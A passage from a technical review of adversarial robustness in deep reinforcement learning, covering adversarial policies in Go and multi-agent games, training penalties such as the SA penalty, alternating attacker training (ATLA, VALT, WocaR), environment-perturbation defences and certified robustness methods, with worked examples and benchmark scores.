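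Greater skill did make weaknesses harder to find. An earlier KataGo network, playing without search or the ban on passing, lost every game to an opponent that placed stones at random. The later network was much harder to beat with such simple tricks, and none worked well once it used even four visits per move. The ring attack took 2,223 GPU-days to train, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had used it before, although Go players had studied KataGo closely since 2019. Superhuman average performance is therefore some evidence that a crude or accidental opponent will fail, but it gives little protection against an opponent trained to beat that particular policy.

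### Beyond Go

Newer work has extended these attacks to other games and to teams. In games where players share some interests, almost any policy looks exploitable, because a partner can always hurt it by refusing to cooperate. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) therefore searches only among adversaries whose behaviour would be the best response to some other player. This excludes adversaries that harm the victim by acting in ways that would be against their own interests with any player.

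*Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) identifies a related problem in attacks that take over one member of a cooperating team. The team may fail because the adversary misleads the others or because it has lost a useful member. In the paper's experiments, making one member act at random was enough to raise the failure rate severely. An attack on a team therefore needs to be compared with a member acting at random, just as the attack on the runner needed the test with the hidden opponent.

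Training an adversary also takes a lot of compute. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) presents MADRID, a method that searches directly for a varied set of game situations in which a fixed policy does badly, without gradients or training. This should reduce the compute needed to find weaknesses, but these situations are a practical threat only if an opponent can bring them about.

*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) applies the idea to models that generate board-game moves. One attacker picks the legal move most likely to make the model reply with an illegal one. Another picks the legal move the model rates least likely, which leads to unfamiliar positions without aiming for an error. Comparing the two can separate the effect of odd play from the effect of play chosen to cause errors, much as the random opponents did in the robot games.

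None of these methods is a defence for Go programs. Tseng and colleagues tested KataGo's networks only up to one from May 2024. They did not attack the larger, stronger networks that KataGo began releasing that month.

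## How can training make a policy more robust?

Training KataGo against its adversaries fixed the weaknesses those adversaries had exploited, but not others. Most other training defences address a simpler threat, an attacker who can change each observation by a limited amount. Some make the policy react less to small changes in its input. Others train it against an adversary, such as a learned attacker or an opponent that pushes a robot the policy controls.

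The obvious way to make a policy more robust is to attack it during training so that it learns from the altered observations, but Zhang and colleagues found that this could do more harm than good. Without an attack, a PPO policy for the one-legged Hopper scored 3,168 after ordinary training but only 174 after training with half the steps under attack. A DQN trained on Pong with half its frames under attack scored 10.1 on clean frames instead of 21, and it still lost every point when attacked.

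The attack used in training may explain part of the PPO result. PPO learns the value of states but not of actions, so the team searched for the altered observation ŝ with the lowest state value. As they point out, this is the value of actually being in ŝ. A harmful observation makes the policy take an action that is bad in the *true* state, and the ŝ with the lowest value may not do that. The experiment therefore counts against this version of adversarial training more than against the general idea.

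### A penalty for changing the action

Zhang and colleagues instead left the training observations unaltered and added a penalty to the loss for shifts in the policy's action probabilities within B(s), the set of observations the attacker is permitted to present in state s. The penalty is based on their SA-MDP theorem, which gives an upper bound on the damage an attacker can do that is lower when the largest possible shift is smaller.

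For a robot, a PPO policy outputs an average command μ(s) for each motor, and the program adds random noise with standard deviation σ. Total variation distance is hard to compute for most distributions, so the penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, another measure of how much two distributions differ. The total variation distance is never more than √(KL/2). For one motor, with the same noise in both cases,

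KL = (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))² / (2σ²)

Suppose an altered observation moves the average command from 0.3 to 0.5, and σ is 0.4. The KL divergence is 0.04/0.32 = 0.125, so the total variation distance is at most 0.25. (Its exact value is about 0.20.) The full loss is

PPO loss + κ · Σₛ max over ŝ in B(s) of KL

where the sum covers the states visited in training and κ sets the strength of the penalty. A policy that gives the same command in every state pays no penalty, so too large a κ produces a robot that hardly reacts to anything. The sum is also a compromise, because the theorem depends on the worst state and not on the total. A policy can have a low total penalty and still react wildly in a few states.

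A DQN has no probabilities to compare, only a top-ranked action a* that either changes or doesn't. Its penalty for each state is

max{ max over ŝ and a ≠ a* of [Q(ŝ,a) − Q(ŝ,a*)], −c }

If the network rates "up" highest on the true screen, but on the worst permitted screen it values "stay" at 0.75 and "up" at 0.70, the penalty is 0.05. Training then raises the value of "up" relative to "stay". Once "up" leads by at least c, a small positive number, on every permitted screen, the penalty stops falling and no longer affects training. The formula treats the network's own choice on the true screen as correct, so when that choice is wrong, the penalty reinforces the same mistake on the other permitted screens.

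### Finding the worst nearby observation

Computing either penalty requires finding the worst ŝ in B(s) for every training state. For the PPO penalty, an ordinary gradient search started at ŝ = s cannot move, because the penalty is at its minimum of zero there and so has zero gradient. Zhang and colleagues therefore used stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which moves the search away from s by adding random noise to each gradient step. Ten steps were enough. For the DQN penalty, they could use PGD.

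Any such search may miss the worst observation, in which case training penalises too small a change. The alternative is to calculate a limit that no permitted observation can exceed. The simplest way is *interval bound propagation*:

1. Write down the range of each input, from its true value minus ε to its true value plus ε.
2. For each unit in the next layer, calculate the smallest and largest weighted sum those ranges allow.
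3. Replace any negative end of the range with zero, as the unit itself does with a negative sum.
4. Repeat for every layer up to the output.

Suppose the inputs are x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.2, and each can change by up to ε = 0.1. One unit computes x₁ + x₂, which lies between 0.5 and 0.9, and another computes x₁ − x₂, which lies between 0.1 and 0.5. If the output is the first minus the second, the method puts it between 0 and 0.8. But the output equals 2x₂, so its true range is 0.2 to 0.6. The calculated range is twice as wide because the method does not account for both units depending on the same inputs. This overestimate builds up in a deep network, and training then penalises changes that no observation could cause.

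A tighter method works backward from the output to express it as a weighted sum of the inputs, and in this example it gives the exact range. It has to approximate any unit that could be either on or off. If a unit's sum can be anywhere from −1 to 1, its output stays at 0 until the sum reaches 0, then rises to 1. The method bounds this bent line above and below with straight lines, a step called *convex relaxation*. The upper line rises from 0 to 1 over the whole range, so it allows an output of 0.5 at a sum of 0, where the true output is 0.

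Zhang and colleagues combined the two methods, which takes a few times as much computation as running the network. Training an Atari agent on one graphics card took about 15 hours with plain DQN, 40 with the search and 50 with the calculated limits. Zhang and colleagues trained the Atari agents without the penalty for the first quarter of the 6 million frames, then slowly raised the budget from zero to its full size.

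On Atari, training a DQN with the calculated limits worked better than training it with the PGD search. In BankHeist, an attack that could change each pixel by one grey level (ε = 1/255) cut a plain DQN's score from 1,308 to 56. The same attack cut the PGD-trained DQN's score from 1,245 to 1,006, but the DQN trained with the limits only fell from 1,235 to 1,232. In Freeway, training with the limits lowered the score without an attack from 34 to 30.

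Training with the SGLD search worked better than training with calculated limits on the robot tasks. On Humanoid, which has 376 inputs, the strongest of five attacks with a budget of 0.075 cut a plain PPO policy's reward from 5,271 to 884. The SGLD policy fell only from 6,624 to 6,074, and the policy trained with calculated limits fell from 6,401 to 4,690. The methods ranked in the same order on Hopper and Walker2d. Both penalised policies also beat plain PPO on Humanoid without any attack. This was probably not luck, because at least 15 training runs per method showed the same pattern.

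Oikarinen and colleagues introduced RADIAL in 2021. As Li and colleagues describe it, the method builds an adversarial loss from the calculated limits and combines it with the ordinary loss. One simple adversarial loss is the worst error the limits allow. If the target for "left" is 2.485 and the network's output is 2.0, the ordinary error is 0.485. If altered screens could move the output anywhere between 1.8 and 2.2, the worst error is 0.685. A loss of this kind penalises changes that make the output wrong, whereas the SA penalty penalises any change that could alter the current choice. RADIAL needs no search for attacks during training, but loose limits can again make training too cautious.

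### When the best action survives the attack

Zhang and colleagues had proved that some problems have no policy that is best in every state under attack, which suggested that designers must trade robustness against performance. Li and colleagues dispute this for most practical cases. They define the *intrinsic neighbourhood* of a state s as the permitted observations that share its best action:

B*(s) = { s′ in B(s) : the best action in s′ is the best action in s }

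The best action here is the one with the highest exact action value Q*, rather than the highest network estimate. If the attacker can only show observations from B*(s), which share the true state's best action, then a policy that takes the best action for what it observes also takes the best action for the true state. It gets the same return under attack as without one, so the ordinary optimal policy is also the optimal robust policy. A 2024 conference paper by the same group reached this result by assuming that attacks never change the best action. The 2025 paper builds that condition into the decision process and extends the analysis to policy-gradient methods.

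If the optimal policy is already robust, training that aims for it should produce robust policies, and it doesn't. Li and colleagues trace the failure to how training measures error. The *p-norm* of an error e is

‖e‖ₚ = (average of |e|ᵖ)^(1/p)

Suppose a network's action values are wrong by 1 in 1 per cent of all states and exact everywhere else. With p = 1, the norm of the error is the average error, 0.01. It rises to 0.1 for p = 2 and 0.63 for p = 10, and approaches the largest error, 1, as p grows. DQN training minimises an average, so a network with this flaw looks almost perfect by that measure. But an attacker who can find the bad states and show the policy an observation from one of them at every step makes it use wrong action values every time.

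A small largest error rules this out, since errors below half the action gap cannot change the choice. In practice training measures the *Bellman error*, the difference between the network's output and its target, because the exact values are unknown. A standard result connects the two:

largest error in the action values ≤ largest Bellman error / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99 and an action gap of 0.02, the Bellman error must be below 0.0001 everywhere to guarantee the right choice. An average error below 0.0001 is not enough.

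Nobody can calculate the largest error over all possible screens, so Li and colleagues train on approximations of it. They report that the resulting methods, CAR-DQN and CAR-PPO, did better than earlier ones on Atari games and MuJoCo robots, both with and without attacks. Concentrating on large errors is risky in games with random outcomes. If an action earns 0 or 1 point with equal probability, an exact estimate of 0.5 still misses each outcome by 0.5, and training could treat this as a flaw in the estimate.

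The theory fits Atari much better than robots because it assumes a finite set of actions. In a game with 18 joystick actions, neighbouring screens usually have the same best action. A robot's best action normally shifts a little with every change in its state. For example, if the best action in state s is 2s, it is 1.00 at s = 0.50 and 1.02 at s = 0.51. No two states share a best action, so the intrinsic neighbourhood of each state contains only that state. CAR-PPO may still work on robots, but the theorem would not explain why.

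Li and colleagues also set aside the rare states where an attack changes the best action. But a small share of the state space can matter a great deal if the agent spends its time there. They raise the same objection against average error.

Nakanishi and colleagues give an example in which robustness does require a different route. An agent has to cross a valley by a short, narrow bridge or a longer, wide one. The short bridge is better in clear weather, but the agent should take the wide one in fog. On the narrow bridge, a small error in the observed position changes which way the agent should steer, so this is the kind of state the theory excludes. Penalizing the agent for reacting to small changes doesn't teach it to choose the other bridge either. To learn that, it has to experience or calculate how an attack would reduce its later rewards.

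### An opponent that pushes the robot

Robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), which Pinto and colleagues introduced in 2017, adds an opponent that applies forces to the robot's body. The next state then depends on the robot's action a and the opponent's force f:

s′ drawn from p(·|s, a, f)

The robot learns to maximise its return while an opponent that applies forces to it learns to minimise that return. Designers limit these forces because the robot would learn nothing if the opponent could pin it to the ground.

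The main benefit is robustness to changed physics. Zhang and colleagues cite the method's success when the test robot had a different mass or the ground had different friction. Pushing the robot during training might prepare it for such changes. For example, an extra kilogram in the torso adds about 10 newtons of downward force when the robot stands still. An opponent that can push with 10 newtons in any direction can produce the same load during training, although it can't fully reproduce how extra mass affects a moving body.

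Robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL) changes the true state but leaves the observations accurate, so the robot never trains on false ones. Nakanishi and colleagues add that RARL's policies are robust in experiments but have no theoretical guarantee of robustness.

### Training the agent and the attacker in turn

Alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA) applies the same idea to observations. The 2021 paper that introduced the SA-RL attacker also proposed this defence, which trains a new attacker alongside the agent. For HalfCheetah, with a budget of 0.15 per input, the loop works as follows:

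1. Start with an agent and an attacker that both have random weights.
2. Freeze the attacker. Let the agent run for a batch of steps while the attacker changes each reading by up to 0.15.
3. Update the agent with PPO so that actions that earned more than expected under attack become more likely.
4. Freeze the agent. Run another batch of steps, with the attacker rewarded as in SA-RL.
5. Update the attacker with PPO on this new batch.
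6. Go back to step 2, and repeat until the agent stops improving. Then discard the attacker and keep the agent.

The agent experiences the later consequences of its errors, so it can learn to take the wide bridge. It cannot learn this from the SA penalty, which compares actions one state at a time.

Training an agent and an attacker in a loop takes about twice as many simulator steps as training the agent alone, because each needs its own. Old data is also hard to reuse, because the attacker's stored experience was collected against an agent that has since changed. According to Nakanishi and colleagues, this is why earlier versions of the loop stuck to methods such as PPO that train on fresh data.

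Training the policy and an attacker in turns can also make the policy worse against the next attack. Suppose an attacker always adds 0.1 to a robot's position reading, and the robot learns to subtract 0.1. If the next attacker subtracts 0.1 instead, the robot's estimate is wrong by 0.2, compared with 0.1 if it had never learned the correction. Ideally, training would reach a point where neither side can gain by changing, but it may circle around that point without settling. Nakanishi and colleagues suspect that this is why alternation did less well in their experiments than it should in theory.

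PA-ATLA, a variant of ATLA, trains the policy against the PA-AD attack, which works better than SA-RL on tasks with many inputs. In Nakanishi and colleagues' tests, PA-ATLA's lowest score was higher than ATLA's only on Ant, the task with the most inputs.

### Estimating the worst case without an attacker

WocaR (worst-case-aware robust reinforcement learning), from Liang and colleagues in 2022, removes the second half of the loop. The agent learns an extra set of action values, W, that predict its return if an attack continues for the rest of the episode. In outline, the target for W after a reward r and a move to state s′ is

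r + γ · min over a′ in A(s′) of W(s′,a′)

where A(s′) contains every action that some permitted observation could make the policy choose. Suppose W is 0.80 for "up", 0.78 for "stay" and −0.60 for "down" in the next state. If an attacker could change "up" only to "stay", the target uses 0.78. If an attacker could also trigger "down", it uses −0.60. States in which one false reading could be disastrous therefore get low values, even if no attack has ever happened there.

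Calculated limits like those in the SA penalty, together with gradient searches, identify A(s′), the set of actions an attacker could cause in state s′. Training then combines W, the worst-case value estimate, with the ordinary value estimates, so the policy does not prepare only for the worst case. The method needs no extra steps in the simulator. But if the limits are loose, A(s′) includes actions the attacker could not cause, and W becomes too pessimistic.

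WocaR's results varied widely between tasks. In tests by Nakanishi and colleagues, it was the most robust PPO method on Walker2d, scoring 4,579 points without an attack and 3,791 under the worst one. On Ant, its score fell from 5,501 to −637. The team also tried combining WocaR with SAC, but this version did not work reliably across the four tasks.

### One set of values for both sides

Nakanishi and colleagues found another way to train against a long-term attacker without running one in the simulator. The attacker's rewards are the negatives of the agent's, so an expected return of 40 for the agent means −40 for the attacker, and the attacker's return doesn't have to be learned separately. Zhang and colleagues had already used the basic form of this identity in their SA-MDP proofs. Nakanishi's team call their version *symmetric policy evaluation* and the training method VALT, for virtual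 alternative training.

The agent's action values are enough to calculate what the attacker gains from any altered observation. Leaving out SAC's bonus for random actions, the value to the agent when the true state is s and it observes ŝ is

V(s,ŝ) = Σₐ π(a|ŝ) Q(s,a)

The agent chooses an action based on its observation, but the action's value depends on the true state. VALT takes a stored step, finds a harmful observation for the state that followed, and uses V under that observation to calculate the target for Q. It then improves the policy on altered observations too. Because each target includes an attack on the next step, the values come to reflect attacks over the whole episode.

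An attacker that always picks the worst observation makes training unstable, so the method softens it. In the version called VALT-SOFT, the attacker picks each permitted observation with a probability proportional to

e^(−V(s,ŝ)/α)

Suppose three permitted observations are worth 10, 9 and 5 to the agent. With α = 2, the attacker picks the worst one 82 per cent of the time, and the average value is 5.8. A very small α brings the average down to 5, the worst case, and a very large one brings it up to 8, the result of picking at random. VALT-EPS is simpler. It finds the worst observation with a PGD-like search, then mixes it with random ones in a fixed proportion.

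For each version, the team proved that repeated updates converge to the correct values as long as the policy stays fixed. In real training, however, the policy keeps changing, and the stored experience comes from older policies that faced different attacks. On Ant, VALT-SOFT became too pessimistic and failed when the agent gathered all its experience under attack. Gathering only half the experience under attack generally worked well.

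### One task and one budget

The table compares the methods on HalfCheetah with an attack budget of 0.15 per input. All the scores come from Nakanishi and colleagues (2025), who trained or ran every policy themselves. Each score is an average over 20 episodes for the median of several trained policies. The last column shows the lowest average under any attack they tested. "Steps" counts all simulator steps during training, including those of a learned attacker.

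| Method | Introduced | Steps (millions) | No attack | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2017 | 5 | 5,917 | −128 |
| PPO with SA penalty | 2020 | 5 | 5,613 | 2,839 |
| ATLA with SA penalty | 2021 | 10 | 5,082 | 3,504 |
| PA-ATLA with SA penalty | 2021 | 10 | 5,137 | 3,235 |
| WocaR with its own penalty | 2022 | 2 | 4,388 | 1,566 |
| SAC | 2018 | 1 | 10,985 | −51 |
| SAC with SA penalty | 2025 | 1 | 6,350 | 2,026 |
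| SAC agent, PPO attacker, SA penalty | 2025 | 6 | 7,487 | 1,823 |
| VALT-SOFT with SA penalty | 2025 | 1 | 5,881 | 3,584 |
| VALT-EPS with SA penalty | 2025 | 1 | 6,027 | 4,647 |

VALT-EPS lost the fewest points under attack and trained on a tenth as many steps as ATLA. It also beat the ordinary alternating loop with SAC by a wide margin, although that loop used six times as many steps. But every defence built on SAC scored much lower than plain SAC when there was no attack. In that setting, plain SAC earned 10,985 points and VALT-EPS earned 6,027.

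HalfCheetah is VALT's best case. On Ant, the more robust of its two versions had a lowest score of 2,757, against 3,196 for PPO with the SA penalty, which trained for more than three times as many steps. On Walker2d, SAC with the SA penalty had the highest lowest score, 5,180, against 4,981 for VALT-SOFT. On Hopper, VALT-EPS narrowly led with 3,212, but plain SAC scored 2,979 without any defence. Nakanishi and colleagues partly attribute this result to SAC's bonus for random actions, and describe plain SAC as fairly robust on Walker2d too. That description contradicts their own results, in which one learned attacker cut plain SAC's Walker2d score from 5,866 to 337.

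The table doesn't isolate the effect of each idea, since most of the methods also use the SA penalty. ATLA did better than the penalty alone on three of the four tasks, but it trained for twice as long. Step counts also leave out some of the computation. VALT-EPS saves simulator time but uses extra computation at every update to search for the worst observation. This tradeoff is good for a real robot, where each step takes time and causes wear, but less so for a fast simulator.

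The SAC policies also faced an attack that uses the agent's own action values. This attack did the most damage to VALT-EPS, whose lowest score would otherwise have been 5,216. PPO does not learn action values, so its policies instead faced an attack based on state values, a kind that Zhang and colleagues had criticised as poorly aimed.

Scores from different papers are even harder to compare. For the SA penalty on Walker2d with a budget of 0.05, Zhang and colleagues reported a lowest score of 2,468 in 2020, while Nakanishi's team reported 281. Nakanishi's policy withstood the older attacks better than Zhang's had, but his team also tested it against attackers trained with SAC, and two of these made it fail. Their comparison leaves out RARL, RADIAL and the CAR methods, so it can't be used to rank them.

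### Rearranging the kitchen

All the observation defences above assume that the attacker alters the numbers the policy receives. *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation* (Wang and Liu, 2025) considers an attacker who instead changes the objects in the environment before the episode begins. The experiments used Overcooked, a game in which two cooks put onions in a pot, wait for soup and serve it. One policy controlled both cooks. The attacker could put an onion or a dish on an empty counter, or onions in an empty pot, and a budget limited the number of these changes. The altered kitchens were all ordinary ones that the agent could have reached from the normal kitchen by its own actions.

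To find harmful arrangements, Wang and Liu recorded normal games and calculated how much each possible change would lower the probability of the policy's usual actions:

estimated effect = −Σₜ (rate at which π(aₜ|sₜ) changes with the input) · δ

Here δ is the change to the input, such as switching the indicator for an onion on a certain counter from 0 to 1. They assumed the object stays in place throughout the game. They skipped changes that the agent had often met in its own games and, from the rest, combined those with the largest estimated effects. The estimate uses gradients at the original input, so it is only approximate for a complete flip, and it ignores possible interactions between objects.

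The attack greatly reduced the rewards of standard agents. They mostly lost their cooking skill, unlike the CoinRun agent, which pursued the wrong goal and ran past the coin. This loss of skill also makes ordinary adversarial training difficult, because an agent that never serves a soup in the altered kitchen earns no reward to learn from.

*Boosted adversarial training* (BAT) therefore begins with imitation:

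1. Record the original policy's action probabilities in the normal kitchen.
2. Train a copy to keep those probabilities in the normal kitchen, and to act similarly when the same situations contain extra objects.
3. For the altered kitchens, soften the target probabilities, so that the copy does not simply learn to ignore the objects. For example, softening can turn 0.88 and 0.12 into 0.73 and 0.27.
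4. Continue with reinforcement learning in a mixture of normal and altered kitchens, so that the agent can learn when the extra objects call for different behaviour.

The second stage usually takes less time than training an agent from scratch. Wang and Liu report that BAT made agents much more robust than existing methods did and also improved their scores in the normal kitchen. They tested it on six layouts of one game, where an attacker could add objects but not remove or move any. A real kitchen allows far more changes, and listing them all would be much harder.

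The method resembles *domain randomisation*, in which designers vary features such as friction, mass or lighting at random between training episodes. BAT changes the arrangement of objects rather than the physics and, more importantly, does not choose the changes at random. Under random variation, a rare failure barely lowers the average return, so training does little to correct it, as with the rare CoinRun levels. An arrangement that makes the agent lose all of its 100 points lowers the average return by only 0.1 if it appears in one training kitchen in a thousand, but by 25 if it appears in a quarter of them.

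Wang and Liu define their goal as the best return in the worst permitted kitchen, but their final stage maximises the average return over the mixture, which also includes some randomly altered kitchens. BAT therefore works like domain randomisation with better-chosen examples. If the attack misses an arrangement, the policy trains on it no more than it would under random variation.

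## Can robustness be guaranteed, or restored while the agent runs?

A policy trained to resist attacks may pass every test and still fail against a stronger attack that nobody has tried. A *certificate* rules this out with a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change the policy's action or return by more than a stated amount. Other defences offer no proof, but they detect or clean altered observations while the agent runs, so the policy needs no retraining.

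### The action with the best worst case

The simplest certificates cover a single decision. The bounds that some defences use as a training loss can also help a trained agent choose its actions. *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lütjens, Everett and How, 2019) does this for a DQN with a method called CARRL. For each action, CARRL calculates a lower bound on the network's action value over every true state that could have produced the observation. The agent then takes the action with the highest lower bound.

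Suppose a robot is approaching a pedestrian whose reported position may be slightly wrong:

| Action | Value at the reported position | Range over all permitted positions |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight | 0.90 | 0.10 to 0.95 |
| Swerve | 0.70 | 0.60 to 0.75 |

A plain DQN goes straight because 0.90 is more than 0.70, while CARRL compares the lower bounds and swerves because 0.60 is more than 0.10. Wherever the pedestrian really is, the best action is worth at most 0.95 and swerving is worth at least 0.60, so swerving loses at most 0.35. Everett, Lütjens and How (2020) prove this bound, which is CARRL's certificate, in *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The calculated ranges are usually wider than the true ones, which can affect the choice. With a calculated lower bound of 0.05 for swerving, the robot would have gone straight.

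The certificate applies to the network's action values, which Everett and colleagues assume are correct. This is a strong assumption, because Li and colleagues argue that wrong action values are the main reason policies fail under attack. Action values are also normally calculated as if all later observations will be accurate. The 0.35 is therefore the most the robot can lose from one altered observation, and it could lose more if the attack continues.

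CARRL can help even where its certificate does not apply. In Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole for up to 200 steps, random noise of up to 0.25 on every reading cut a DQN's score from 199 to 141, and CARRL raised it to 180. The certificate covered only errors of at most 0.05. If the noise on the four readings is independent, all four errors are that small on only about one step in 600, so almost none of the improvement was certified.

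### Certifying a whole episode

If a certificate shows that an attack can't change any action in an episode, the return can't change either. This argument fails if even one step lacks a certificate, including a step where the action barely affects the return. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) therefore certifies the return directly and allows some actions to change.

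In this method, the agent adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every input before the policy receives it. The attacker has one budget B for the whole episode, measured by the *L2 norm*, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The attacker can use the whole budget on one frame or spread it over several.

The idea comes from *randomised smoothing* of image classifiers. Adding noise turns one image into a distribution of possible inputs, and an attack shifts that distribution without changing its shape. If the shift is small compared with σ, the old and new distributions overlap so much that the probability of any given answer can't change much.

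This argument fails for an attacker who adapts from step to step. The agent's first action may reveal the noise it drew, and the attacker can use that to choose the next perturbation. Suppose the attacker adds 0.1 at the second step if the first noise value was positive and subtracts 0.1 if it was negative. Over the two steps together, half the cloud moves one way and half the other, so its shape changes and the classifier proof no longer applies.

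Kumar and colleagues found a proof that does:

1. An attacker who makes random choices is no stronger than the best attacker who makes none.
2. Once the history up to some step is fixed, the remaining noise is an ordinary Gaussian cloud. In the worst case, only the length of the remaining perturbation matters, not its direction or timing.
3. The last perturbation can therefore be merged into the one before it without weakening the worst case. Repeating this puts the whole budget into one input number at the first step.
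4. The problem now has only one dimension. In the worst case, the agent wins whenever that number plus its noise is below a threshold, and the attacker raises the number by B.

If the agent wins with probability p when nobody attacks, its probability of winning under any attack within the budget is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For p = 0.95, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.64. A budget equal to σ lowers this to 0.64, which guarantees a win rate of at least 74 per cent. Kumar and colleagues construct a one-step game in which the attacker lowers the win rate to exactly this bound, so no formula can guarantee more without assumptions about the game.

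### Certified and measured returns

One of their test games was a version of Pong that ends after the first point, usually in about 100 steps. The table applies the formula to a hypothetical agent that wins 95 per cent of these games with noise of σ = 0.1. The last two columns show how much the attacker could change each pixel of an 84 × 84 frame by spreading the budget evenly over one frame or over 100.

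| Budget B | Guaranteed win rate (%) | Change per pixel, one frame | Change per pixel, 100 frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 87 | 0.0006 | 0.00006 |
| 0.1 | 74 | 0.0012 | 0.00012 |
| 0.2 | 36 | 0.0024 | 0.00024 |
| 0.3 | 9 | 0.0036 | 0.00036 |
| 0.84 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.001 |

The last row covers the attack by Huang and colleagues that changes every pixel of every frame by 0.001, and the guarantee is useless there. Adding more noise would extend the guarantee to larger budgets, but it would also make the ball harder to see, which lowers p.

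Kumar and colleagues estimated the real agents' returns from 10,000 episodes each, so their certificates hold with 95 per cent confidence. In one-point Pong and Cartpole, the smoothed agent's guaranteed return was higher than the return an undefended agent earned under attack. They do not claim this for their other two tasks.

The smoothed agents' measured returns under attack were well above the certified returns. It was unclear whether the certificate was too pessimistic or the attack too weak. The attack averaged the network's output over 128 random draws of noise, but the agent acts on a single draw that the attacker can't predict.

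The certificate was useless for a full game of Pong, which ends when one side has 21 points. The formula has to hold even for games in which one early perturbation ruins everything that follows, but each point in Pong is nearly independent of the ones before it. If disturbing one point takes a budget of 0.3, disturbing 25 points takes 0.3 × √25 = 1.5, yet the certificate has to allow for all 25 being lost with a budget of 0.3.

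Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, certify returns in a way that takes the particular game into account. Their agent averages each action value over many noisy copies of the observation and takes the action with the highest average. No perturbation with an L2 norm below r can then make it choose action b instead of its top choice a, where

r = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(uₐ) − Φ⁻¹(u_b)]

and u is the average value rescaled so that the lowest possible value is 0 and the highest is 1. Suppose the averages in Pong are 0.80 for "up", 0.78 for "stay" and −0.60 for "down", on a scale from −1 to 1. The rescaled values are 0.90, 0.89 and 0.20. An attacker might then cause "stay" with a perturbation of just 0.028σ but needs at least 1.06σ to cause "down".

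A computer can use these limits to search for the worst possible episode. At each step it follows every action the attacker might make the agent take, and the lowest return among the resulting episodes is the certified return. The noise is averaged out before the agent acts, so the attacker gains nothing by adapting to it. But the search works only if the game itself has no randomness, and it grows quickly with the number of steps. With two possible actions at each of 30 steps, there are about a billion episodes to check, unless many of them lead to the same states.

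Wu and colleagues applied their certificates to DQN agents from nine training methods. In the game Freeway, the certified return of the more robust agents equalled their measured return under PGD over a wide range of budgets, so no attack within those budgets could have lowered the return further. In Pong, the search gave a certificate above zero only for small budgets. Some agents earned the same return under PGD but had very different certificates, so it was impossible to tell from an attack alone which was safer.

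Newer bounds still have the same problem with long episodes. One version of Pedley and colleagues' 2025 bound uses the average shift in action probabilities over the states the policy visits, instead of the shift in the worst state. It keeps the very large constant from the SA-MDP theorem, so even the average shift has to be tiny for the bound to be informative.

### Changes that no certificate covers

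Many natural changes are far larger than these certificates allow. For example, moving a coin that covers 16 pixels and differs from the background by 0.5 changes 32 pixel values by 0.5 each. The L2 norm of that change is 2.8, while the guarantee in the Pong table is already nearly worthless at 0.3. The certificates also do not protect against an opponent who merely behaves oddly.

Changed dynamics also invalidate a certified return. Kumar and colleagues estimate p by playing the game, so if the ball later moves faster, p changes and has to be estimated again.

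A certificate for the return is also useful only if the reward reflects what the designer wants. Liu and colleagues' attacks make an agent unsafe by *raising* its reward, which a guaranteed minimum reward does not prevent. Policy smoothing can help if the designer knows which outcomes to certify, because its theorem applies to any yes-or-no outcome and also gives an upper limit on its probability, Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + B/σ). If a smoothed car crashes in 1 per cent of episodes, an attacker with a budget of B = σ can raise this to at most about 9 per cent.

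### Training for a larger certified radius

Certificates can also guide training. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (Ahmed, 2026) trained four simulated robots to reach their goals on an 8 × 8 grid. All four use the same PPO policy. Each observes a 5 × 5 window, encoded as 75 zeros and ones that mark obstacles, other robots and the direction of its goal. A robot that makes a wrong move can block the others.

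The first stage combines adversarial training with the SA penalty and a similar penalty for random noise. The attacks come from a frozen copy of the original policy, because training against an attacker that kept adapting made the new policy stop exploring. Ahmed also kept the version of the policy that did best under attack instead of the one that did best without attacks. The second stage adds a small reward for a larger *certified radius*, the largest L2 change that provably leaves the smoothed policy's action the same.

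Ahmed tested each policy under 21 attack settings, including random sensor faults. Success is the percentage of robots that reach their goals.

| Training | No attack | Average under attack | Worst setting | Average certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 95.8 | 73.3 | 2.5 | 0.088 |
| Adversarial training | 96.7 | 92.4 | 59.2 | 0.139 |
| Adversarial training, then radius term during play | 95.0 | 94.8 | 77.5 | 0.141 |
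| Adversarial training, then radius term on recorded play | 57.5 | 61.4 | 0.8 | 0.207 |

The last policy has the largest certified radius but performs worst when run. It learned from recordings of another policy, then reached situations that the recordings did not contain. A large radius shows that a policy's actions stay steady when its input is perturbed, even if those actions are wrong.

The certificates do not guarantee the success rates measured in the table. Changing all 75 inputs by 0.20 gives a perturbation with an L2 norm of 1.73, about 12 times the best policy's average certified radius. The certificates also apply only to a version of each policy that adds noise and takes a vote, which reaches about 65 per cent of the goals without any attack. Ahmed therefore uses the radius only to compare policies.

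The attack results are also hard to reconcile. Ahmed attributes the 2.5 per cent to a one-step FGSM attack with a budget of 0.20. But PGD, with the same budget, ten steps and the best of five starting points, left the same policy at 72.5 per cent. PGD should normally do at least as much damage as FGSM, so either the PGD attack was weak or the 2.5 per cent came from another setting. The average gain from the radius term is small, at 2.4 percentage points.

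Rounding these inputs to 0 or 1 would be a simpler defence, because it undoes any change of 0.20, but Ahmed ruled out any processing between the sensor and the policy.

### Detecting altered observations

A detector checks each observation before the policy uses it. For example, it can predict the next frame from earlier ones and raise an alarm if the real frame differs too much. *Advancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning with an Ensemble Defense Approach* (Mohan, Rößle and colleagues, 2025) cites frame-prediction detectors that found up to 100 per cent of altered inputs in some benchmarks.

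An attacker who knows about the detector can include it in the attack. If D(x′) is the detector's alarm score and J is the attacker's usual loss, the attacker searches for the observation that maximises

J(x′) − λ · D(x′)

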